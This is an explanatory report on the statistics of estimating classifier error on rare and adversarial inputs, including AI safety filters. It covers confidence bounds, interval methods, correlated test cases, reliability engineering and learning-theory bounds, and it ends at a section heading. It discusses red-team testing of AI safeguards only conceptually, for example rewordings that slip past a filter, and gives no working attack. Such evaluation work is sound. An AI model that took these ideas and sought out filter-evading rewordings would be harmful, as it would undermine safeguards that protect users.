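# Estimating a Classifier's Error on Rare and Adversarial Inputs from Sparse Test Data

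## What is being estimated and why rare inputs are hard to test

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one answer from a fixed set. A spam filter, for example, reads an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". A language model also counts as a classifier once somebody scores each of its outputs as a pass or a fail. People usually estimate how often a classifier is wrong by running it on cases with known answers and counting the mistakes. This works well for common mistakes, but badly for inputs so rare that the test contains few or none of them, and for inputs that someone designs to fool the classifier. Both kinds of input matter most where a single mistake can do serious harm, as in medicine, driving, and the safeguards that AI companies place around their models.

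### Error rates and the distributions behind them

Before anyone can measure how often a classifier is wrong, they have to settle which inputs count and how much weight each one gets. That choice is the input distribution. For a deployed filter it is usually the stream of requests that reaches it. Write D for the distribution, f for the classifier, x for an input and y for its right answer. The error rate e is the probability that the classifier is wrong on an input drawn from D:

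e = P( f(x) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up the language-model case in the same way. Given an input distribution, a model and a yes/no property of the model's output, they estimate the probability that the property holds. In this report, the property is "this output is an error", and the judge is the person or model that decides whether it holds.

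The choice of distribution can change the estimate substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but about 0.07% of users active in a given week do, a difference due only to the unit of counting. Meta counts views of rule-breaking content rather than posts, because the number of people a post reaches may range from none to a million.

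Test sets chosen for difficulty have a different distribution from ordinary traffic. OpenAI ran its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and scored 92% of the responses as compliant with its desired behaviour. The other 8% is an error rate on conversations chosen because models tend to fail them, and OpenAI warns that such rates do not represent average traffic.

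A yes/no classifier can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of positive cases (for a safety filter, harmful requests) that it fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Each is an error rate within a slice, which is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as being harmful, being in a particular language, covering a particular topic or using a particular type of attack. Estimating any of these rates requires a held-out sample, meaning labelled cases that nobody used to train or tune the classifier. Training cases are unsuitable because the classifier has already been fitted to them.

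### A filter that sees ten million requests a day

Suppose a filter screens ten million requests a day for harmful ones, and 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. OpenAI gives the same rate, 0.01%, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The filter receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, and if its miss rate is 5%, it lets 50 of them through.

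Suppose also that the filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusal rate for harmless queries during a month in which its own filter ran on live traffic. With almost ten million harmless requests a day, this produces about 5,000 false alarms, alongside 950 correct flags. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones. In total, the filter makes about 5,050 errors a day, an overall error rate of roughly 0.05%. Only 1% of those errors are misses, so the overall rate mostly measures false alarms.

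Suppose the evaluator draws 20,000 requests at random and pays people to label them all. The sample will contain two harmful requests on average, and there is a 13.5% chance that it contains none. Each request has a 5-in-a-million chance of being a miss (1/10,000 times 5%), so the expected number of misses in the sample is 0.1 and the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. In the other 90% of samples, the evaluator calculates a miss rate of zero, or cannot calculate one because the sample contains no harmful requests. A sample that does contain a miss will typically have one miss among about three harmful requests, which gives an estimated miss rate of 33% for a filter whose true rate is 5%. To collect 100 misses by random sampling, the evaluator would have to label about 20 million requests, which is two full days of traffic.

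The rarer the failure, the more random tests it takes to find one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. Wu and Hilton make the same point about estimates. When the true probability is well below 1/n, the average over n random samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To get reference values for probabilities as small as one in a billion, they ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per setting. That is feasible for a tiny model whose output can be checked automatically, but not when a human has to read each case. Even in simulation, random testing can take too much computation. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*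 (2018), a study of simulated driving and humanoid walking, found that reliably obtaining a single failure this way could take more computation than the entire training run.

Such gaps sometimes arise because the test does not resemble real use. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a test can miss failures even when its queries come from exactly the deployment distribution. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a failure has a one-in-a-million probability per request, a test of 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of containing it, while the filter's ten million daily requests will contain about ten such failures.

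Testing only on harmful requests would help, but somebody has to find them first. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a random search takes an average of 10,000 labels to find each one. Searching only the requests that the filter flagged takes far fewer labels, but it can't find any harmful requests that the filter missed.

### What an overall error rate implies about a slice

Divide the inputs into slices that do not overlap and together cover everything. If slice k makes up a share qₖ of the distribution and the classifier's error rate within it is eₖ, the overall error rate is the weighted sum

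e = q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + … + qₖeₖ

For the filter, the harmful slice contributes 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 and the harmless slice contributes 0.9999 × 0.0005, or about 0.0005. No term in the sum can be negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a slice with share q, this means

error in the slice ≤ e / q

and of course it cannot exceed 1. This is all that the overall error rate implies about a slice, and for small slices it is very little. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy has e = 0.001. In a slice that makes up 10% of inputs its error rate is at most 1%. In a slice that makes up 1% it could be 10%, and in any slice rarer than 1 in 1,000 the classifier could be wrong on every single input. A "filter" that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate on the traffic described above, with a miss rate of 100%.

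*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this limit is always reached if one can choose the slice after seeing which cases the classifier got wrong. For a deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) with overall error rate e, the error rate on the worst-off fraction α of a dataset is exactly the smaller of 1 and e/α, because the worst-off fraction is filled with errors first. With 90% accuracy, for example, the worst 10% of cases are the ones the classifier got wrong.

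Choosing among several models at random can lower the error rate on the worst cases without changing average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues take five models, each 90% accurate, with at least four of the five right on every case, and answer each case with a model picked at random. Average accuracy is still 90%, but no case fails more than 20% of the time, so the error rate on the worst tenth of cases falls from 100% for a single model to 20%. Language models usually sample their answers too, so if each prompt is tested only once, a 10% failure rate could mean either that a tenth of prompts always fail or that many prompts fail occasionally.

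A slice assembled from known errors is also a rather artificial worst case, because people need guarantees for groups such as Portuguese speakers or patients over 50, not for "the inputs this classifier gets wrong". But evaluators often cannot name the group with high error beforehand, because it is defined by a combination of properties. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, illustrate this with a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its error varied considerably across groups defined by both age and race, and looking at age and race separately did not show this variation.

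They propose a compromise in which the evaluator lists the attributes that matter and sets a minimum share α. The method then estimates the highest average loss among subpopulations that those attributes can define and that make up at least α of the population. For warfarin, they suggest α = 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or older. The evaluator can also fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share for which the model still meets it. For moderately small groups, the method is much more informative than e/q. But it still has to estimate from data how the loss depends on the attributes, and a 5% share is 500 times as large as 1 request in 10,000.

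Large platforms' published figures show the same gap between overall and slice error. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in an earlier quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The figures cover different periods, but they are compatible. Most content is never close to being removed, so mistakes can be a tiny share of all content and still make up 8 or 9 of every 100 enforcement actions.

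### Adversarial error

Everything so far weights inputs by how often they occur. Adversarial error does not. It is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong. If N(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself, then

adversarial error = P( some x′ in N(x) has f(x′) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

The evaluator must define which changes are permitted, and a permitted change must not alter the correct label. For images, Carlini and colleagues give the common rule that no pixel may change by more than a small amount; for malware, the altered program must still do its damage. For the filter, N(x) might be the set of all rewordings of a harmful request x that ask for the same thing.

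Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, place adversarial risk between expected risk and worst-case risk. Expected risk is the average loss over the distribution, which random sampling estimates well. Worst-case risk is the highest loss on any possible input, which nobody can compute without searching the whole input space. Adversarial risk is the average, over ordinary inputs, of the highest loss in the neighbourhood of each. They observe that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input.

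Suppose that for every harmful request, one rewording in a million gets past the filter. Ordinary users almost never happen to use it, so the miss rate stays at 5%, while the adversarial error on harmful requests is 100%. If someone finds a rewording that works and publishes the method, and everyone with a harmful request starts using it, misses rise from 50 a day to 1,000 even though the filter hasn't changed. A change in the input distribution, especially one that an adversary chooses, can make very rare failures common, which Wu and Hilton give as a reason to care about them.

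Carlini and colleagues offer an argument that favors testing the worst case over averages. If a powerful adversary who is trying to make a system misbehave cannot do it, that is strong evidence that chance will not do it either. But the argument requires a truly powerful adversary, and a worst-case measure also discards information. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that adversarial risk ignores how the classifier does on nearly all of the permitted inputs. Its example is a medical image classifier that withstands every small change on 80% of scans but often fails under ordinary scanner noise on the other 20%. Adversarial risk alone would not reveal those misdiagnoses, because it treats a scan that fails under one rare perturbation the same as a scan that fails under most of them. How often a scan fails matters when the perturbations are random noise, but mostly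 not when an opponent can search for them.

### Estimates, bounds and counterexamples

A test can yield a point estimate, an upper confidence bound or a counterexample, and they do not support the same decisions.

A point estimate is a single best guess at the error rate, usually the share of errors in the sample. It suits decisions where overestimating and underestimating the rate are about equally harmful, such as how many reviewers to hire or which of two versions of a filter to keep. It is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because a small sample with no errors gives an estimate of zero.

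The evaluator wants an upper confidence bound for that decision, which is a value computed from the sample so that, at the stated confidence, it is at least as high as the true error rate. Meta publishes a 95% range for common violations, which it illustrates with 18 to 20 views in every 10,000. For rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, its samples often contain too few cases to estimate a range, so it gives only an upper limit, for instance 4 views in 10,000. Meta cautions that small movements in this limit between reports may not reflect any real change.

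A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose the evaluator finds no misses in the 20,000 random requests. The 95% upper bound on misses as a share of all traffic is then about 0.015% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or 1,500 misses a day. Since only 1,000 harmful requests arrive each day, the evaluator cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the filter misses all of them.

A found counterexample is one input that the classifier gets wrong. It refutes any claim that the classifier never fails, gives engineers something to fix, and may be reason enough to hold back a release if an attacker could reuse it. Unless it came from a random sample, it doesn't show how often the classifier fails. Anthropic reports that people it asked to attack its newer filter made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand queries. That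 rate measures how much effort these particular attackers needed, not the chance that a harmful request gets through. Someone who already knew the vulnerability might need only one attempt. A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because any particular attack gives only a lower bound on the true adversarial risk, as Uesato and colleagues stress.

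## Bounding the error rate from a random held-out sample

The bound of 0.015% from 20,000 requests without a miss is one case of a general calculation. Suppose the evaluator draws n held-out cases at random from the distribution D, and each case has the same probability e of being an error, whatever happened on the other cases. The number of errors S then has a binomial distribution:

P(S = k) = C(n, k) · eᵏ · (1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

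where C(n, k) counts the ways to choose which k of the n cases are the errors. The formula assumes that the sampling really was random and that the labels are right, and neither is easy to arrange for rare inputs.

### What a test without errors shows

The probability of seeing no errors at all is (1 − e)ⁿ. It is close to 1 when e is tiny and shrinks as e grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of e at which this probability reaches 5%, so the evaluator sets (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for e:

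upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For 1,000 cases without an error, the formula gives 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound. If the true error rate is above the bound, a test without errors had less than a 5% chance, so the method sets the bound too low at most one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that a particular filter has an error rate below 0.3%, which would also depend on how plausible a low error rate was before the test.

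At 95% confidence, the number of error-free cases needed is about 3 divided by the bound, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the same bound takes about 460,000. Raising the confidence therefore takes about 50% more cases, while a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many. The size of the population hardly matters. If the filter catches all of 3,000 randomly drawn harmful requests, its miss rate is at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, whether it receives a thousand harmful requests a day or a million.

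When the test contains k errors, the exact bound is the value of e at which the probability of seeing k or fewer errors falls to 5%. For rare errors, this is again a constant divided by n: 4.74/n after one error, 6.30/n after two and 16.96/n after ten. An evaluator who finds one error in 300,000 cases can claim that the rate is at most 1.6 in 100,000. Reaching the original target of 1 in 100,000 would have required about 474,000 cases with only that one error.

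The formula assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance, so the evaluator cannot simply test the missing 174,000 cases and claim that the filter meets the target if they are clean. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the first 300,000 cases are clean in 5% of tests. In another 2.6%, they contain one error and the extension is clean. The evaluator would then pass the filter 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and each further extension would raise that figure. An evaluator who plans to allow extensions has to use a stricter limit from the start.

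### How many errors an estimate needs

An evaluator who wants an estimate of e, rather than just a ceiling, needs to see errors. The standard error of the observed rate S/n is √(e(1 − e)/n). Dividing by e gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − e)/(ne)) ≈ 1/√(ne)

The product ne is the expected number of errors, so the precision of the estimate depends on the number of errors found and hardly at all on the number of cases tested. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 errors, which gives a 95% interval of about ±20% of the estimate. Narrowing the interval to ±10% takes nearly 400 errors. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, prove that this scaling also holds for an interval with guaranteed coverage, so a better formula can't avoid it.

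To observe 100 false alarms from the filter, we need 200,000 harmless requests, which are easy to collect. Observing 100 misses requires 2,000 harmful requests, and finding that many by random sampling requires the 20 million labels calculated earlier.

Which approximation to the binomial is safe also depends on the expected number of errors, ne. If e stays fixed while n grows, the central limit theorem applies and the observed error rate is approximately normal. If e shrinks as n grows, so that ne stays at some value λ, the number of errors instead approaches a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of k errors is exp(−λ) λᵏ/k!. This distribution is lopsided when λ is small. Its probability of zero errors, exp(−λ), falls to 5% at λ = 2.996, which again gives the rule of three.

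A large n therefore doesn't make the normal approximation safe. Bai and Lam bound the approximation's error at about 0.47/√(ne(1 − e)), even when the true variance is known. With five expected classifier errors, this bound is 21 percentage points, which guarantees very little. With 100, it is still nearly 5 points, although the approximation's actual error is usually much smaller. They also point out that the common advice to use the normal approximation once a test has found, say, 30 errors is circular, because concluding from 30 observed errors that about 30 were expected already relies on a similar approximation.

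### Comparing the intervals

Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is valid for any error rate and sample size. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of test cases. This limit is 5% when t = √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases. If the classifier makes no errors on those cases, the exact 95% upper bound is only 0.3%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it must also hold for a classifier that is wrong half the time, whose results vary far more than those of a classifier that is rarely wrong. Its margin also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion cases without an error.

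The upper bound of the normal interval is the observed rate plus a multiple of the estimated standard error. If the test finds no errors, both terms are zero, and so is the bound. Wilson's interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate value of e instead of at the observed rate. It keeps the candidates within z standard errors of the observed rate. With no errors, its upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

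The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities directly, as in the calculations above. Because the number of errors is a whole number, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval usually has a more than 95% chance of containing the true error rate.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about e before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which covers the range from 0 to 1. After S errors in n cases, it becomes Beta(a + S, b + n − S), and the upper bound is the 95th percentile of this new distribution. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all error rates are equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1.

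The table shows one-sided 95% upper bounds on the error rate for a test of 1,000 cases. It also includes a bound that Bai and Lam derive from Chernoff's inequality, which accounts for the observed error rate varying less between samples when errors are rare.

| Method | No errors | Five errors | Covers at least 95% at every error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.87% | 4.37% | Yes |
| Chernoff | 0.60% | 1.42% | Yes |
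| Normal | 0% | 0.87% | No |
| Wilson | 0.27% | 1.02% | No |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.30% | 1.05% | Yes |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.30% | 1.05% | Very nearly |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.19% | 0.98% | No |

The choice of prior matters most when the test finds no errors. The bounds from the two priors in the table then differ by a third, compared with about 7% after five errors.

Two simulation studies measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated the small benchmarks now common for language models. They drew 100 accuracy values uniformly between 0 and 1 and, for each value, generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which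 resamples the observed results many times, also fell short. It can't help after a test with no errors, because every resample will also have none. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage even on small tests, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide.

The simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When the two distributions match, a Bayesian interval is guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched cases, with models that were mostly good or mostly bad. In those cases, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal-approximation intervals, and often better.

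Bai and Lam fixed the true probability at one in a million and ran 100,000 simulated tests at each of several sample sizes. With five expected errors, 95% normal intervals contained the true probability about 87% of the time, Wilson intervals 96% and exact intervals 98%. With 30 expected errors, the figures were 93.1%, 94.5% and 95.5%. Wilson intervals therefore under-cover for rare events by only about half a percentage point in these tests. They did worst when sampling stopped after a fixed number of errors rather than a fixed number of cases. When it stopped at five errors, their coverage fell to 92.5%, while that of normal intervals reached 95.7%.

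Bai and Lam advise using the exact interval when the stated confidence must hold, and the Wilson interval otherwise. This is closer to Bowyer and colleagues' advice than it first appears, and most of the remaining difference arises because the two studies define adequate coverage differently. Bowyer and colleagues average coverage over all accuracies, drawn uniformly. Only one model in a hundred then has an error rate below 1%, so poor coverage for rare errors would barely affect the average. Bai and Lam want an interval that works at the true probability, however small it is. Average coverage is a reasonable criterion for someone who compares many models on many benchmarks, but good coverage on other filters doesn't help someone who has to approve a single one.

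The exact bound seems the better choice for that purpose, and it is only slightly higher than Wilson's. After 1,000 test cases with no errors, the exact bound is 0.30% and Wilson's is 0.27%. If the true rate is just above 0.27%, there is a 6.7% chance that the test finds no errors and Wilson's bound is too low. The exact bound is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate.

### Cases that resemble each other

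All these intervals assume independent cases. An evaluator who needs 1,000 harmful requests might write 100 and have a language model reword each into ten versions. If the filter misses one version of a request, it will probably miss other versions of it, so the ten results carry less information than results from ten unrelated requests would.

Let m be the number of cases in each cluster and ρ the correlation between errors on two cases in the same cluster. The variance of the observed error rate is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 182. If the test finds no errors, the exact formula gives a bound of 1.6% for 182 cases, compared with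 0.3% for 1,000.

The correlation ρ can't be estimated from a test with no errors. The standard correction, which Bowyer and colleagues also tested, sums the products of deviations from the average for every pair of cases in a cluster. With no errors, every deviation is zero, and so is the corrected standard error. The value of ρ has to come from earlier tests that did contain errors, or from an assumption.

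The correct value of ρ does not fully determine the bound, because it fixes the variance of the results but not the probability of a clean test. Bowyer and colleagues simulate clusters by drawing each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution. In a model of that kind with ρ = 0.5, a clean test of 100 clusters of ten gives a bound of about 1.0%, lower than the 1.6% from the effective sample size. A safer method is to count each cluster as a single case that fails if any of its versions fails, which gives a bound of 3%. This bound holds for any correlation within clusters, because the share of equal-sized clusters with at least one error can't be smaller than the share of individual cases that are errors. The clusters must still be independent of each other.

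In the clustered simulations, the corrected normal intervals also contained the true value too rarely on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size, though it again had the advantage of assuming the model that had produced the data.

Often nobody knows which test cases are related. For this situation, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for tests without failures, and include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation. Such doubt deserves some weight because strongly dependent cases tend to pass or fail together, so a long run without errors is more likely if the cases are near-copies of each other.

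### Reusing the test set and setting thresholds

The 5% risk applies to a single filter that the evaluator chose before looking at the results. Suppose a team tests 100 filters on the same 1,000 cases, and every filter has a true error rate of 0.5%. Each filter has a 0.67% chance of making no errors on the test. If the filters fail independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one makes no errors. The team would pick that one and report a bound of 0.3%, which is below its true error rate.

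The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk equally among the 100 candidates, so each filter gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005. Since −ln 0.0005 is 7.6, the bound after a test with no errors becomes 7.6/n instead of 3/n, or 0.76% for 1,000 cases. This works however the filters' errors are related, because the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities. For k candidates the constant is ln(k/0.05), which grows slowly, reaching only 16.8 for a million candidates.

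Counting the candidates is hard when developers see the test result, change the filter and test it again, because the later filters depend on the earlier results and the list isn't fixed in advance. The evaluator can still bound the number of candidates if feedback is limited. Suppose the developers follow a fixed procedure and learn only "pass" or "fail" after each of 20 rounds. There are then at most 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, each leading to one final filter, and the constant is about 16.9. If the developers can read the individual failures, they can repair exactly those cases, and the number of filters they might end up with is too large for this correction to be useful. The final filter then needs a new test set, because the old one has become training data.

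The same problem arises with decision thresholds. Most filters compute a score for each request and flag those that reach a threshold, so each threshold defines a different filter. Suppose the team wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and has 1,000 benign cases. It sets the threshold at the highest benign score so that exactly one case in 1,000 triggers the filter, which means that a single case determines the threshold.

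Another sample of 1,000 would have had a different highest score, and so given a different threshold. If the scores have no ties, the true false-alarm rate of a threshold chosen this way follows a Beta(1, 1000) distribution. Its average is 0.1%, but 90% of the time it lies between 0.005% and 0.3%. For a filter with ten million requests a day, that range is 500 to 30,000 false alarms a day. The team can't tell from the original sample where in this range the true rate falls, because the observed rate in that sample is 0.1% by construction. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%, the team needs to set the threshold at the highest score among about 3,000 benign cases, which is another form of the rule of three. It should then measure the miss rate at that threshold on harmful requests that weren't used to choose it.

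### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft and nuclear engineers faced these limits decades before language models had safety filters. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this isn't excessive. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft may contain many critical systems.

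*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to check a similar requirement by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies, it would still take an average of 114 years.

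They also examine two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, the failure probability of a program fell from 0.98 per input after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement. The last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second.

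Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that the only way they see to rule this out is another long run without failures. The filter's failure-free test results therefore do not carry over to a retrained version.

Redundancy is the other way to avoid this much testing. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails with probability one in a million, and failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3 in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence requires observing the joint failures, which takes as much testing as before. When Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.

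The same argument applies to filters used in series. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they would miss 0.25%, or 2.5 of the 1,000 harmful requests a day. If both miss the same requests, 50 a day get through. An evaluator can tell these cases apart with a few thousand harmful requests, but confirming independence for filters that each miss one in a million would take trillions of them.

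Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could meet their requirement after 16 days of testing. A classifier partly fits this description because it can run on stored inputs on many machines at once. But its answers need checking, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking can make a test slower than normal operation.

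In their short retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the doubts are now about other matters, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure that judges the answers can be trusted. They also reject the fixed numerical limits, such as 1 in 10,000, that others had attributed to them. What a test can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

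Littlewood and Strigini's best-known result is Bayesian. If a system has run for a time t without failing, and the observer started with no preference among failure rates, the chance that it survives for a further time s is t/(t + s). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

Likewise, under a uniform prior on its error rate, a classifier that has made no errors in n cases will make none in the next m with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 300,000 requests without an error, the filter has a 2.9% chance of handling the next day's ten million without one. This is consistent with the earlier bound of 1 in 100,000, which allows 100 errors a day. To show that misses average no more than one a year, the evaluator would need about 1.1 million harmful requests without a miss, or three years' worth.

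### Adding evidence from outside the test

The team knows how it built the filter and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge as a prior, and a strong enough prior greatly reduces the number of tests needed.

Littlewood and Strigini object that the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. They consider a system that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to accept that it meets this requirement after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer already gave the system a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised this to 50%.

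A development method's good track record also gives only limited assurance about its next product. If the method has succeeded all n times, and the observer began with no opinion about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has about an 8% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such evidence with test results helps somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

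A more recent approach, conservative Bayesian inference, is designed to use prior knowledge without overstating it. The assessor commits to only a few defensible beliefs, then uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose the team is 90% sure, before testing, that the filter's error rate is at most one in a million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is at most 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly one in a million, with probability 90%, or just above 1 in 100,000. About 83,000 clean cases then raise the confidence to 95%, compared with 300,000 for the ordinary bound. If the team is only 50% sure, it needs about 327,000, and the prior has saved nothing. (The 95% is now a degree of belief about this filter, so the two figures don't mean quite the same thing.)

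The saving is only as trustworthy as the initial 90%, which has to come from a source other than the test. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* (2020) concludes that the conservative approach supports useful claims for certain ranges of required reliability and prior belief, but that some targets remain too high to verify in practice. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) gives a reason for caution about the prior, which is that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities have been "so often wrong".

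The remaining option is to require less reliability from the component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appears. Designers must then get the rest of the required safety from separate mechanisms. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test cases without a failure, which is a large but feasible test.

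## What training-set size and learning theory can guarantee

A team that can pay for a few hundred thousand test labels may have trained its filter on 100 million labelled requests, and it can count the filter's mistakes on all of them. The formulas for a held-out sample don't apply to that count, because training selected the filter for doing well on those same requests. Learning theory provides bounds that account for this selection.

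Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalization bound as an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + ε(n, δ)

A test-set bound has a similar form, but its margin depends only on the test's size and the number of errors found, because nobody used the test cases to choose the classifier. The margin of a generalization bound usually also grows with the number of classifiers that training could have produced.

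### Counting the possible classifiers

Suppose training picks one classifier from a finite set H that the team fixed before seeing any data. Consider a member of H whose true error rate is above ε. The probability that it gets all n training examples right is below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−εn). The probability that at least one such member gets them all right is therefore at most |H| · exp(−εn), where |H| is the number of classifiers in H. Setting this to δ gives a bound for a classifier that makes no training errors:

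error rate ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

This is the earlier correction for picking the best of 100 filters, with |H| in place of 100.

If the chosen classifier makes some training errors, the derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality instead. For a single classifier, the probability that its training and true error rates differ by t or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Adding this up over H and setting the total to δ gives

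gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Both bounds cover every classifier in H at once, so it doesn't matter how the training algorithm made its choice.

A model that takes one million bits to describe (125 kilobytes, small by current standards) is one of 2^1,000,000 possible models, so ln|H| is about 693,000. With 100 million training examples and 95% confidence, the gap between training error and true error is at most 5.9 percentage points. If the model makes no training errors, its true error rate is at most 0.7%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 in 100,000, the team would need 69 billion training examples without an error, or, with the original 100 million, an error-free model that fits in about 180 bytes. With a held-out test, the team would need 300,000 error-free cases for the same guarantee, whatever the size of the model.

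The bound for misses is worse because only harmful requests provide information about the miss rate. If the 100 million training requests are a random sample of traffic, about 10,000 of them are harmful. Dividing 693,000 by 10,000 gives a bound of 69, which is vacuous because every classifier's error rate is at most 1.

The same counting applies when training consists of choosing a prompt for a fixed language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length, which can make bounds vacuous when examples are few. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), ln|H| for 50-token prompts is 541, so a prompt that gets 1,000 labelled examples right is guaranteed only an error rate of at most 54%.

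### VC dimension, compression and PAC-Bayes

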